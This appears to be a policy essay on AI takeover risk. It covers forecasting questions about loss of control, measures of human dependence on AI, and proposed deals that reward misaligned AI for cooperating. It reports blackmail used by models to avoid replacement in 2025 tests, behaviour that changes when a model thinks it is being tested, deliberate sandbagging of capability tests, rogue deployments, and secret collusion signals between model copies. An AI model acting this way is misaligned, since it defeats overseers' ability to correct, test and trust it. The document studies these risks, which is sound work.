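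The forecaster could truthfully report any of the three totals. If one newspaper printed the 6 percent figure and another the 30 percent figure, readers might conclude that experts disagreed by a factor of five, even though both figures came from the same person.

The second question is also ambiguous. A forecaster who doesn't count a bargain under threat as a genuine trade would add the 7 points for concessions and answer 17 percent. Under the summit's wording, the answer might be 30 percent, or 27 percent if the forecaster doesn't count a deliberate handover as disempowerment.

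The choice of question also affects which policies seem to work. Suppose better defences lead AI systems to bargain in two thirds of the cases where they would otherwise have killed large numbers of people. The forecast of mass death falls from 6 to 2 percent, and the forecast of seizure from 10 to 6 percent. But the forecast of concessions rises by 4 points, so the chance of losing control is still 30 percent. Avoiding those deaths would be an enormous achievement, but a government that tracked only the forecast of mass death would wrongly think it had removed most of the risk from AI.

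### How to draft a question

A first draft of a question might read, "Will AI permanently disempower humanity by 2100?" Forecasters could interpret almost every word differently. The following steps turn it into a question that they can answer and a judge can resolve.

1. State who must hold power. "AI" could mean a system acting on its own or a tool in the hands of a dictator. For loss of control, specify AI systems that no person, company or government can correct, stop or replace. Then say how much of the world they must govern, for example countries with at least half of its population.

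2. List the ways in which AI could gain power, and ask for a probability for each. Force, threats, trade, gradual delegation and deliberate handover cover most cases. Add a rule for mixed cases, such as assigning each one to whatever removed the last practical chance of reversal. People who don't count honoured trades as takeover can then subtract them, and everyone else can keep them.

3. Ask about deaths separately. Useful bands are less than 1 percent of people, 1 to 10 percent, and more than 10 percent within five years. An average would hide the difference between Greenblatt's and Levin's views. Say whether a person whose mind an AI has altered without consent counts as dead.

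4. Replace "permanently" with something people could observe. Nobody in 2100 will be able to check whether a collapse lasts a million years. A judge could check whether governments had been unable to regain control for ten years in a row. "Unable" needs a definition too, since a government may be free to switch off an AI but only by cutting off its citizens' food or electricity. One option is to count a government as unable if it tried and failed, or if trying would probably have killed more than 1 percent of its population.

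5. Fix the date and state any conditions. The ten years must end by the deadline, so a question that closes in 2100 covers losses of control that begin by 2090. Asking about 2050 as well helps to distinguish forecasters who expect an early loss from those who expect a gradual one. If the forecast assumes rapid AI progress, the headline should include this assumption. In the LEAP survey, it changed the median expert's forecast for 2100 from 2 to 10 percent.

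6. Choose a judge whom both sides trust. Rosenberg and colleagues asked whether, by 2030, most people who had thought carefully about aligning AI would agree on a theoretical solution. Experts chosen by the worried group would decide. A positive answer would have cut that group's median forecast of existential catastrophe from 25 to 2 percent, but would not have changed the sceptics' forecast at all. A better panel would have members from both sides and from several countries, with a fixed rule such as a 60 percent majority.

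Forecasters must predict the panel's decision, not the share of its votes. In an earlier LEAP wave, the institute asked experts what percentage of panellists would choose each of several descriptions of AI in 2030, but reported the answers as the probabilities of those scenarios. It corrected the wording after critics objected. A vote share and a probability can differ widely. A forecaster who is confident that 23 percent of a panel will vote yes should put the chance of a 60 percent majority close to zero.

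A panel that judges this question after a loss of control may depend on AI for its information, or may not be free to say what it thinks. The question should therefore state what happens if no independent panel can meet. Recording the result as unresolved is safer than recording it as a "no". For distant outcomes, the institute has rewarded forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers, so that they do not have to wait until 2100 for a result. This encourages them to think carefully, but also to stay close to the consensus.

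After these steps, the main question might read:

> By 31 December 2100, will at least 60 percent of an independent panel agree that AI systems make the most important decisions of governments that together rule at least half the world's population, and that for the past ten years no person, company or government has been able to correct, stop or replace those systems?

Forecasters would then divide their probability of "yes" among the five ways of gaining power and the three bands of deaths. A separate question should cover how good or bad they expect each outcome to be, because people who agree that humans have lost control may still disagree about consent, welfare and the other tests of catastrophe.

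Before collecting any forecasts, the drafter should test the question on a few people who disagree about AI. They should each read short descriptions of futures and decide independently whether each one counts as a "yes". The descriptions might include a future where every government has granted its AI systems a veto, one where nobody understands the pension rules any more, and one where the world has voted to hand power to a friendly AI. If the testers disagree, the question needs another draft. A trial like this could have revealed the disagreement about AI successors before the summit's organisers sent out their survey.

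## Measuring how much control humans still have

AI developers mostly test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. If a model reaches a set threshold, the developer adds safeguards or delays its release. These tests help prevent violence, but a country can lose control of its power grid to an AI that is far below the threshold if the AI runs the grid well and the country no longer has people who could run it instead.

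Suppose a day without the AI would cost the country \$40 million. While the old operators are still employed, they can take over in two days, so switching the AI off costs \$80 million. Ten years later they have retired, and training replacements takes 45 days, so switching it off costs \$1.8 billion. The same AI would get the same score on every test of its abilities. But if it threatened to stop work, ministers would now have reason to grant demands costing up to \$1.8 billion, whereas before they had reason to refuse any that cost more than \$80 million.

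General measures of AI progress don't capture this either. According to Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself*, the company's models could complete software tasks that would take a person about four minutes in March 2024, and tasks that would take 12 hours two years later. That increase doesn't show whether a government could manage without the models. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) adds that benchmark scores may not reflect how much work companies automate, or whether people can still oversee it.

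Four other quantities would be more informative: how much AI production still depends on people, how much people would lose by switching a system off, how many important decisions people still review, and how often people take back authority they have given to AI.

### How far AI production still needs people

Mohseni recommends monitoring how much of the labour, chips and power that AI systems use still requires humans, because this dependence is one of the two sources of human leverage in the bargaining model. The best current data cover only research labour inside AI companies. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's research and development as of August 2026. "Leads" means that the AI completes most of a task from a general request, while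 a person supervises, corrects it and approves the result. Claude at least "collaborates" on more than 90 percent of the work.

The company reported these figures about itself. Companies also survey their staff, but those surveys have problems too. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI risks, reviewed a survey Anthropic used in a risk report. It recommended a bigger sample, different framing and more detailed answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. Staff may also overestimate how much AI helps them. Anthropic thinks the true productivity gain is a bit lower than its employees say, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

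A larger flaw is that the share of work AI does is a poor measure of how much it still depends on people. Suppose AI production requires 100 kinds of work and AI does 95 of them, while people do the other five, which include repairing power lines and maintaining chipmaking machines. If all 100 are essential, production would soon stop without people, even though the measured share is 95 percent. Automating the last five would raise that share by only five points but end the dependence. A useful index would therefore track the jobs that are hardest to automate and estimate how long stocks of chips and spare parts would last if people stopped doing those jobs.

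Chan and colleagues suggest tracking the number of human researchers, the use of computing power, and the share of research spending that goes to capital. These measures would improve our understanding of AI research but would not cover the mines, factories and power stations it relies on.

### The cost and time of switching a system off

An operator could measure the effects of losing the AI by switching it off in one district for an hour, and later for a day. It would record what stopped working, how much money the stoppage cost and how long people took to restore the service. If recovery took longer every year, that would be a warning that people were becoming less able to manage without the AI, even if the AI was working perfectly.

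Published evidence is much less direct. Anthropic reports that people who use Claude Code, its programming agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. This shows heavy use, but not what would happen if the agent became unavailable. A programmer might switch to a competing product in an afternoon, while a hospital that used AI for ten minutes a day to set drug doses might have much more trouble replacing it.

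Operators also need to know what is running before they can switch it off. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR judged it plausible that agents at the four companies could begin a small "rogue deployment", in which AI agents keep working on their own and no human knows about it, and that they might have a reason to do so. This finding is a reason to doubt that an off-switch would reach every copy, but it doesn't show how long a company would take to find and stop the agents, or what this would cost.

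Part of the cost of switching off an AI system depends on what competitors do. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports Anthropic's argument that one laboratory pausing development alone would only change who leads. A bank that switched off its lending AI might likewise lose customers to banks that had not. Drills should therefore produce two estimates of the cost, one for an operator that switches off alone and one for all operators switching off together. If the first is much higher than the second, an agreement between competitors could restore some control.

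### Decisions that nobody reviews

Chan and colleagues propose that companies report how they use AI in high-stakes decisions. Until companies do, computer code offers the best data on whether human review is keeping up. Bodkin and colleagues analysed code changes in open-source projects from 224 organisations, comparing early 2024 with the nine months to June 2026. The median regular contributor submitted 183 percent more code in the later period.

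People still reviewed about 80 percent of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, the same share as in early 2024. But the number of comments they wrote per thousand lines fell to 46 percent of its early 2024 level for these changes, and to 36 percent for changes that showed signs of AI use. Among accounts that used automation to submit very large numbers of changes, the share that a person reviewed fell from about 50 percent to below 30 percent. So a count of reviewed changes would not have shown most of the decline in attention.

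The figures have several weaknesses. By the end, 17 percent of changes showed signs of AI use, but contributors can use AI without leaving any signs. Reviewers approved AI-assisted changes without a formal review somewhat more often than other changes, but this difference disappears when every contributor has equal weight. Review among the high-volume accounts also fell less, to about 40 percent, if the comparison includes only projects that were active throughout. Most code changes are not consequential decisions, and nobody has comparable figures for decisions about loans, prison sentences or military targets.

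Counting reviews is also a poor measure of human control if reviewers don't understand what they approve. One Anthropic employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Bodkin and colleagues also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which software developers had to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI understood it less well and, on average, did not work significantly faster.

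Bodkin and colleagues therefore propose testing people instead of counting their approvals. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research and ask those responsible to explain it at short notice, without help from AI. If nobody on the team could explain an important part, the company would have to pause any release that depended on it. If a fraction *f* of all projects would fail and the auditors examine *n* projects at random, their chance of finding at least one failure is

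$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If a quarter of projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits give a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5 percent would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. No leading laboratory has tried the method yet, and auditors might disagree about what counts as understanding. A ministry could also use this approach by asking officials to explain a random sample of the benefit decisions they had approved.

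AI could do some of the reviewing. The Decoder reports that Anthropic studied past bugs that had disrupted its Claude website and found that an AI reviewer could have prevented about a third of them. AI review could make the software safer while leaving people with even less understanding of how it works.

### Authority given and taken back

A government could keep a public register of every power it gives to an AI system. Each entry would record what the system may decide, who can overrule it, when the permission expires, and whether anyone has tried to withdraw it. The record of withdrawal attempts would provide evidence for the reversibility test that *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* applies.

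The closest existing proposal is for AI companies to list what their AI systems have permission to do. Chan and colleagues consider this one of the easier measures to start with. The lists would cover only AI research, and they wouldn't show whether anyone could withdraw the permissions.

Even a complete register could overstate how much control humans still have. Suppose a government has given AI systems 200 powers, tried to take back 20 and succeeded 19 times. The success rate is 95 percent, but officials probably started with the powers that were easiest to recover. The other 180 might include all the most important ones. Choosing some powers at random and trying to take them back for a month would give a fairer estimate.

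A register would also miss authority that people give up informally, as when an officer stops questioning the targets an AI recommends. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that studies that follow military organisations over time might detect such changes before the worst effects occur. Researchers would first have to agree on what to measure.

Existing estimates of how fast institutions lose their abilities can't replace measurement. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* assumes that capacity erodes by 8 percent a year, which would halve it in about eight years. It also tests rates from 3 percent, which would halve capacity in about 23 years, to 15 percent, which would halve it in about four. The assumption draws on older research about outsourcing and on a study that found people lost 10 to 15 percent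 of a skill per month when they relied on AI. Losing 10 percent a month would add up to a 72 percent loss in a year, so this evidence could also support a much faster decline than 8 percent a year.

### People who hand their judgement to chatbots

Individuals also delegate to AI, and their chatbot conversations provide unusually detailed evidence of this. *Who's in Charge?* analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. An AI model rated how far each conversation could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement with the AI's, or lead the user to hand over personal decisions.

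The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day would produce 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 percent of those on software development. Some users asked for the exact words to send to a romantic partner, apparently sent them unchanged, and came back for the next message.

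Signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. In 0.018 percent, they had taken an action that didn't reflect their own values, and they often regretted it. The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never tell the chatbot.

Users gave conversations with moderate or severe risks better ratings than average, so a company that trains its chatbot to please customers could make the problem worse. Among conversations on which users gave feedback, these risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The reason is unclear because the kinds of people who give feedback may have changed.

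Other evidence suggests that most people keep control of the task. The investment platform Webull reports that in an August 2026 study by Anthropic and Stanford researchers, users set the direction in nearly three quarters of conversations and usually adapted Claude's answers before using them. Some users understood those answers better than others.

All this concerns private life more than power over institutions. *Who's in Charge?* notes that losing a skill doesn't necessarily disempower anyone, since people who navigate by satellite instead of by the stars still get where they want to go. Someone who lets a chatbot write their love letters can still vote against the government. The same habit would matter much more in a judge or a minister, and a study of consumer chats can't show how common it is among them.

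### What negotiation experiments have found

How much humans keep in a settlement with AI could depend on how well they bargain. Two experiments compare how people and AI systems negotiate.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which groups of three traded coloured chips. Each player began with ten chips of each colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, while each player had a private value for every other colour, between 10 cents and \$1. If a player who values a blue chip at 20 cents sells it for a green chip to a player who values it at 90 cents, the seller gains 30 cents and the buyer gains 40.

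The researchers recruited 216 people, who each played two games and kept their gains from one as a bonus. They then gave the same starting positions to groups of language models and groups of Bayesian agents, programs that infer what others value from the trades they accept or refuse. In the three-colour version, human groups achieved 59 percent of the greatest possible joint gain, and groups of OpenAI's GPT-4o achieved 62 percent. Across all versions, the Bayesian agents achieved 74 to 80 percent, and groups of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved 42 to 45 percent.

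Humans and GPT-4o got similar results in different ways. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for. The language models often offered more than they asked for, sometimes at a loss, and other models usually accepted. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they offered, and the other players often refused.

This experiment doesn't show that GPT-4o bargains as well as a person, because humans never played against AI and the scores measure the whole group's gains. If a model sells a chip for too little, its partner gains exactly what the model loses, so the group's score stays the same. Against a tougher opponent, the model could lose a lot by selling at such low prices.

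*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) pitted humans against AI in a conquest game based on *Risk*. Four players compete for 12 territories, and each has a secret goal of controlling two particular regions. Players can see only the territories they hold or border. They can negotiate in private, but deals aren't binding. Forty students and staff at one university played 82 games, each against three AI models. The researchers then replayed the same starting positions with AI players only.

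| | Humans | Mixed AI models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 83.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |

The humans won 41.5 percent of their games, compared with the 25 percent expected of a player with no advantage. They bargained harder than the AI models and rarely promised to send troops to help an opponent. But they won only 34 games, and a simple margin of error runs from about 31 to 52 percent. Their win rate is statistically indistinguishable from that of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model in the experiment, which played against other AI models rather than people.

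The human advantage over the weaker models may also be easy to remove. O'Neill and colleagues gave AI players new instructions and tested them on a larger set of starting positions. Telling them to negotiate more aggressively raised their win rate from 22.2 to 30.9 percent, and telling them to deceive when necessary raised it to 32.7 percent, about halfway to the human figure. Players who could not negotiate won only 12.3 percent of games.

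Neither experiment can predict who would do better in a negotiation over control of a country, because the players in both start with roughly equal power, cannot switch each other off, and have little to lose. In high-stakes bargaining, skill matters only within the limits set by what each side would get without a deal. In the earlier example of an AI that was almost certain to win a war, even the best human negotiators could get no more than 24 percent of the resources.

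The experiments give a reason not to count on AI systems to be generous. The models' willingness to make concessions depends partly on their instructions, and one sentence can change it. The conquest game also shows that deals are unreliable without enforcement, since both humans and AI models broke about a third of theirs.

### Threats to avoid replacement

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether AI models would use threats to protect themselves. It gave models access to a fictional company's emails, which revealed that an executive planned to replace the AI that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96 percent of trials, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent.

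The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, and they knew of no such case in real use. Developers have since replaced these models and changed how they train new ones, so the percentages are not estimates for current systems. METR's 2026 conclusion about rogue deployments covers newer models in real companies, but it is about agents that act in secret, not agents that make threats.

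Both kinds of evidence matter for concession under threat, because an AI must have leverage and be willing to use it. That leverage can come from a person's secret, as with the executive in the 2025 test, or from people being unable to do without the AI, as with the ministers in the power-grid example.

Reassuring test results are also open to doubt, because a model may behave well when it detects that it is being tested. In one version of the 2025 tests, researchers prompted Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It attempted blackmail in 55 percent of the trials where it labelled the situation real, but in only 7 percent of those where it labelled it a test.

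### Why an aligned AI might hide its abilities

An AI may also have a reason to make tests of its ability useless by doing badly on them. Suppose humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. Mohseni proves that, under certain conditions, every highly capable AI will then hide its capability, even if it is aligned with humans.

Let *V* be what an AI gains if humans let it continue, *c* the cost of hiding its capability, and *q* the chance that the test detects the deception. An honest AI is halted and gets nothing. Hiding is worthwhile if

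$$(1-q)V > c$$

With *V* = 10, *c* = 2 and *q* = 0.3, hiding is worth 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5. An aligned AI may have a stronger reason to hide than a misaligned one, because it also values the good it could do for people if they let it continue.

The proof requires several other conditions:

- Capable AI systems are no more or less likely to be aligned than weaker ones.
- Humans expect to lose, on average, by letting a highly capable AI continue, because they can't tell which ones are aligned.
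- Highly capable AI systems are not too common.
- Each side follows a definite strategy and does not choose at random.

Suppose humans gain 1 from a weaker AI and 2 from a capable aligned one, but lose 6 from a capable misaligned one. If half of the capable systems are misaligned, humans lose 2 on average by letting a capable system continue, so they halt any that they identify. Suppose also that 20 of every 100 systems are highly capable. All 20 hide their capability, and the test catches 6. The other 14 pass as weak, along with the 80 that are weak.

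Humans still do better to let these 94 systems continue, since they gain 80 from the weak ones and lose 28 from the others, for a net gain of 52. An honest test would have given them 80. If more than about 42 percent of systems were highly capable, a low score would be too unreliable for humans to want to act on, and the result would not apply.

Aligned and misaligned systems hide for the same reason, so a government that catches a system hiding can't conclude from that alone that it is misaligned.

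The most questionable assumption is that AI systems care about continuing and understand what the test is for. Mohseni cites research in which language models deliberately underperformed on capability tests after researchers induced them to. This shows that models can hide their abilities, but not that they all have a motive to do so. An AI that placed no value on continuing would have no reason to hide them.

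Better detection would help, since in the example hiding stops being worthwhile once the test catches more than 80 percent of attempts. Humans could also change the rule, and Mohseni advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone. If humans let an AI continue once it had shown that it was both capable and aligned, an aligned AI would have a reason to be honest. But this would require a reliable test of alignment, and a misaligned AI would also try to pass it.

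An AI that performs badly on purpose can distort tests of its abilities more easily than measures of how much people depend on it. It can pretend not to know how to run a power grid, but a ministry can count the people who still know how and use a drill to check whether they can do it. Companies might hide their dependence from regulators or investors, so someone independent would need to run the drill.

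## Making deals with AI systems without giving control away

An AI has good reason to hide its goals and abilities if humans will shut it down once they discover them. Several researchers therefore propose rewarding misaligned AI systems for revealing themselves and cooperating. Such deals could help prevent a takeover, but a badly chosen reward could give AI the control that humans were trying to keep.

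### Paying an early misaligned AI to cooperate

In 2025, Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* argued for bargaining with misaligned AI systems while they are still weak. A schemer is a misaligned AI that acts strategically and hides its goals. The proposal opens with a story set in March 2028, when an AI company relies on a schemer that is too weak to take over. The model mostly does as it is told, but it sabotages safety research when it can, and nobody finds out. In December the company deploys a more capable model that is also misaligned, and this eventually leads to an AI takeover. A deal with the first model might have prevented the takeover.

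Under such a deal, the company would donate money to a foundation required to use it to further the model's interests. In return, the model would demonstrate its misalignment, stop its sabotage, report any security flaws it knew about, and not try to take over the company. It might also reveal the secret signals its copies use to protect each other when one copy monitors another.

Redwood Research limits the proposal mainly to AI systems with no more than about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control of the future. Newer models will soon replace such a system, so it can succeed only if a successor takes over and serves the earlier model's goals. The successor might happen to want the same things, but developers could make this less likely by changing the training data between models. The successor might also reward the earlier model for its help, but the two cannot agree on terms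 because the successor does not exist yet. Finally, the earlier model could try to shape its successor's goals in secret. This would be hard, since its developers failed to align a model even though they could work openly.

Suppose that without a deal, the early model has a 1 percent chance of controlling the future, a later misaligned model has a 49 percent chance, and humans have a 50 percent chance. With the early model's help, humans would have an 80 percent chance, so they offer the model 5 percent of all future resources if they win. If humans keep their promise, the model can expect 0.8 × 0.05 = 4 percent of the resources instead of 1 percent, and humans can expect 0.8 × 0.95 = 76 percent instead of 50 percent. If the model is otherwise indifferent to who wins, it should accept as long as it estimates more than a one in four chance that humans will keep their promise.

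Many schemers might accept far less than 5 percent. A model might care mainly about its own well-being, or about a cause such as animal welfare, and humans could satisfy either concern with few resources.

### Why payment comes later, and why an AI might believe in it

The foundation would keep most of the money in escrow until the transition to advanced AI was over and society was stable. By then, people might have tools that could read the early model's motives from stored records, so they could check whether it had ever sabotaged its work. The delay would also give the model a reason to keep its word, because it would be paid only in a future where humans were still in control. Delayed payment would not suit a model that strongly preferred its reward now.

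This arrangement has a commitment problem because the humans might not keep their promise. AI systems are not legal persons, so a model could not sue a company that refused to pay. The foundation's trustees would make contracts on the model's behalf, and the model would mainly have to trust them instead of the company. Redwood Research would choose trustees who cared about this task and bind them legally as far as possible.

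Companies could build trust by paying models immediately for anything they can check immediately. They could also promise never to lie to a model when its instructions contain a marker that only the company can produce. This would be a change, since safety researchers often deceive models, as they did with the invented emails in the blackmail tests. Negotiating is also riskier for the model than for the company, because the company keeps what it learns while the model normally forgets the conversation. Redwood Research therefore suggests promising to compensate a model for revealing that it is misaligned.

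*Agenda* proposes another way to protect what each side reveals. Humans and the AI would each send an AI delegate into a sealed "negotiation box". The delegates would bargain there, publish only the result, and then have their memories wiped. Even this would leak some information, because the terms of a deal hint at how strong each side's position was.

### Compensation for AI systems that did not help a takeover

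*Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* proposes a standing promise to all AI systems. Humans would reward any AI that cooperated with them when it could have helped other AI systems take over. They would give this reward once they had solved alignment and become so rich that even a huge reward would take only a small share of their wealth. They would also reward any AI that admitted it wanted to disempower humans, and would do so almost immediately. Because this immediate reward must not create new risks, it might be computing time in a secure environment or a donation to a cause the AI cared about, but not resources that the AI could spend freely.

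The proposal includes a formula for when an AI would cooperate. Let *U*ₜ be the value to the AI of a takeover, *U*꜀ the value of the compensation, and Δ the amount by which its defection would reduce humans' chance of winning. The formula works if *P* is humans' chance of winning even when the AI defects. The AI then cooperates if

$$P \times U_c > \Delta \times (U_t - U_c)$$

Suppose a takeover is worth 100 to the AI and *P* is 0.6. If its defection would reduce humans' chances by 5 percentage points, the AI will cooperate for compensation worth about 8. If its defection would reduce them by 15 points, the compensation must be worth more than 20. An AI that believed it had only an even chance of being paid would need a promise worth twice as much.

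Humans might need to give up very little to offer an AI a reward it values a fifth as much as a takeover. Some AI systems might get everything they wanted from a trillion dollars, so a takeover would offer them nothing more. An AI whose satisfaction rose in proportion to its resources would want a fifth of what a takeover would bring it. Developers could also make a takeover less valuable by giving each generation of models different initial goals, so that an early model would gain less if a later one took over.

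Developers could instead try to train models to cooperate, which the proposal recommends wherever they can detect bad behaviour in time. But training can't reward cooperation that nobody can recognise until years later. Rewarding confessions during training would also teach every model to say it was misaligned, whether or not it was.

### Replacing one large promise with many small trades

An AI that accepts a promise of future payment may have to wait decades to learn whether humans will keep their word. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, instead propose many small exchanges, with AI systems allowed to make contracts, own property and sue over damage, as corporations already can.

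Their argument starts from current law, under which an AI is its developer's property. A company will want to retrain or replace a partly misaligned AI because a better-aligned one would be worth more to it. The AI can foresee this and knows the law will support the company. Each side can either attack, by trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. The table gives the AI's payoff first and the humans' payoff second.

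| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI ignores | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans ignore the AI, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. If humans attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same is true for humans. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if they ignored each other. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and its result depends on how the payoffs rank, not on their exact values.

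A contract not to attack would not solve the problem, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. A legal right not to be shut down does not reliably help either. Suppose that under this right humans can still exploit the AI, but they leave it 1,500 and keep 3,500. The AI would rather obey than fight for 1,000, so there is peace. But if attacking a passive opponent brought 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have only 3,999 to divide. The AI would need more than 1,000 to obey, and humans would need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone, so no division could satisfy both. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw the right, because everything it gives the AI is taken from them.

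Trade can benefit both sides. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it likes. In the model, each trade under an enforceable contract is worth 3 to each side, and an attack ends all trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking.

### When trade would not keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting (valuing later gains less than earlier ones) and say that including it would generally just increase the number of trades needed. But if the AI values each trade 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series of trades is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, so attacking remains better. Trade is worth more than attack only if the discount is below 0.06 percent per trade. For an AI that trades every day, that limit is about 20 percent a year, which a patient AI could easily meet. For one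 that trades once a year, the limit is 0.06 percent a year, which is extremely demanding. These thresholds are not predictions, because the payoffs are invented, but they suggest that frequent trade would keep the peace better than occasional large deals.

The result also requires that neither side can foresee a last trade, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge in a footnote. Suppose an AI expects to have no use for human work after another 1,000 trades. It can then gain 3,000 by trading and 5,000 by attacking, so it attacks. They accept that this could happen but think it could take a very long time, particularly if computer chips limit what AI systems can do, because people don't need those chips to live. If energy is the limit, an AI has more reason to let people starve and use the energy itself.

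Even in the best case, conflict remains a stable outcome alongside peace, because each side still does better to attack if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant AI systems rights early, before they become dangerous, to show that humans intend to cooperate.

They make an exception for the most capable AI systems, which could defeat humans while losing almost nothing or would gain nothing from trading with them. They write that rights would not restrain such a system: "We are dead either way." Weak systems also matter little to their argument, because humans can control them with or without rights. The proposal is meant for the wide range of capabilities in between.

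Rights could make matters worse if an AI in this middle range used its earnings to become strong enough to attack safely. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. AI systems would not be allowed to improve themselves without human oversight, buy weapons or invest in political influence, and they might have to keep records of how they used computing power. They would have no right to copy themselves freely and no general right to privacy. An AI with money and contracts would have something to lose if it broke these rules. Humans could also keep an off-switch, which would help deter an attack even if it worked only some of the time.

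The model covers when the two sides would fight, but not who would make the important decisions in peacetime. AI systems could obey every contract and still come to own most of the economy. Salib and Goldstein consider the worry that early rights could create a "point of no return". They reply that people would unite to withdraw the rights after a frightening event, such as a failed takeover. This reply is much weaker against a gradual loss of control, which might never produce such an event.

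### Objections to making deals

An AI might not believe that humans will pay. Once humans had prevented a takeover, they would no longer need its help and might not want to spend resources on goals they found worthless. *Let’s compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* argues that payment would be morally right and very cheap by then, and that many of the people who made the promise might still be alive to keep it. This argument supports modest rewards better than enormous ones. An implausibly generous offer could make the AI more suspicious.

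Humans have a similar problem, because they can't reliably tell whether an AI is misaligned. A harmless model might read about the payments and claim to be a schemer to get one. A model might also agree to a deal in one conversation and ignore it in the next, perhaps because it behaves like several characters. Redwood Research suggests training the model on documents about its deal and paying it only if it was both scheming and able to help. Some evidence is easy to check, such as a reported security flaw, but checking claims about motives would require better tools. If those tools were themselves advanced AI systems, humans would have to trust them to decide who deserved payment.

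Critics also fear that once bargaining with AI becomes normal, individual researchers will start negotiating on their own authority. An AI that is good at manipulation might persuade one engineer to give it network access in return for a scientific discovery. Defenders reply that some people would make such bargains anyway, and that an official channel would at least give the AI a safer alternative. Being able to make a deal without everyone's agreement is useful when a few people offer their own money, but dangerous when they offer access or legal immunity. A company could reduce this danger by specifying who may negotiate, recording every conversation and telling its models that nobody else's promises count.

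A very large promise to an AI would itself be a loss for humans. In one example from *Agenda*, an AI thinks it has a 20 percent chance of taking over and asks for 20 percent of everything in return for not trying. If the developers reveal defences that reduce its chance to 5 percent, its share falls accordingly. Humans do better in both cases than they would by fighting, but they still give up part of the future they could have kept with a well-aligned AI. Better alignment and security therefore reduce how much humans have to concede. *Agenda* also warns against rewarding an AI for creating a threat, since this could encourage others to threaten harm.

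Pope Leo XIV raised a different objection in his address to AI scientists on 30 October 2026, reported in Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*. He warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. He also called for human oversight of decisions about life, freedom and the use of force, according to InfoVaticana's *León XIV advierte sobre la inteligencia artificial* (2026).

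His warning applies to the proposal for contract and property rights. If an AI can own money and be held liable for damage it causes, its developer may try to blame it for a disaster that better testing would have prevented. The law could guard against this by keeping the developer liable too, as a company's directors can sometimes be liable alongside the company. The foundation proposal avoids much of the problem because human trustees hold the money and sign the contracts, and the AI does not need to become a legal person.

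### A procedure for judging a proposed deal

Anyone who has to assess an offer to or from an AI can work through the following steps.

1. Establish who has the authority to make the promise. A company can pledge its own money, but only a legislature can create a legal right, and it cannot bind other countries. No company or government can promise a share of the universe on behalf of humanity.

2. Check whether the concession would increase what the AI could demand next time. To do this, compare what humans would lose by refusing the AI's demands before and after the deal. A donation to a cause the AI likes usually changes little. Computing power, secrecy, influence over laws or protection from shutdown could change a great deal.

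3. Find out whether humans could reverse the concession, who would do it and what it would cost. Treat payment and authority differently here. A payment should be hard to cancel, since the AI will not trust it otherwise, but authority should be easy to take back. Humans should therefore pay with things they can afford never to recover.

4. Decide what would count as compliance, who would check it and when. Pay now for results that people can check now, and later for the rest. If only another AI can do the checking, ask whether it would benefit from a particular answer.

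5. Repeat the assessment for a much stronger version of the AI. If that version would no longer want to comply, humans must still be able to stop it. The deal can set an expiry date, or require a new agreement before the developer makes the AI more capable.

Humans should refuse a deal if it includes a concession that shifts power to the AI and cannot be reversed, whatever the deal's merits, while they can still bear the consequences of refusing. They can often fix a deal's other weaknesses by changing its terms.

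### Two offers compared

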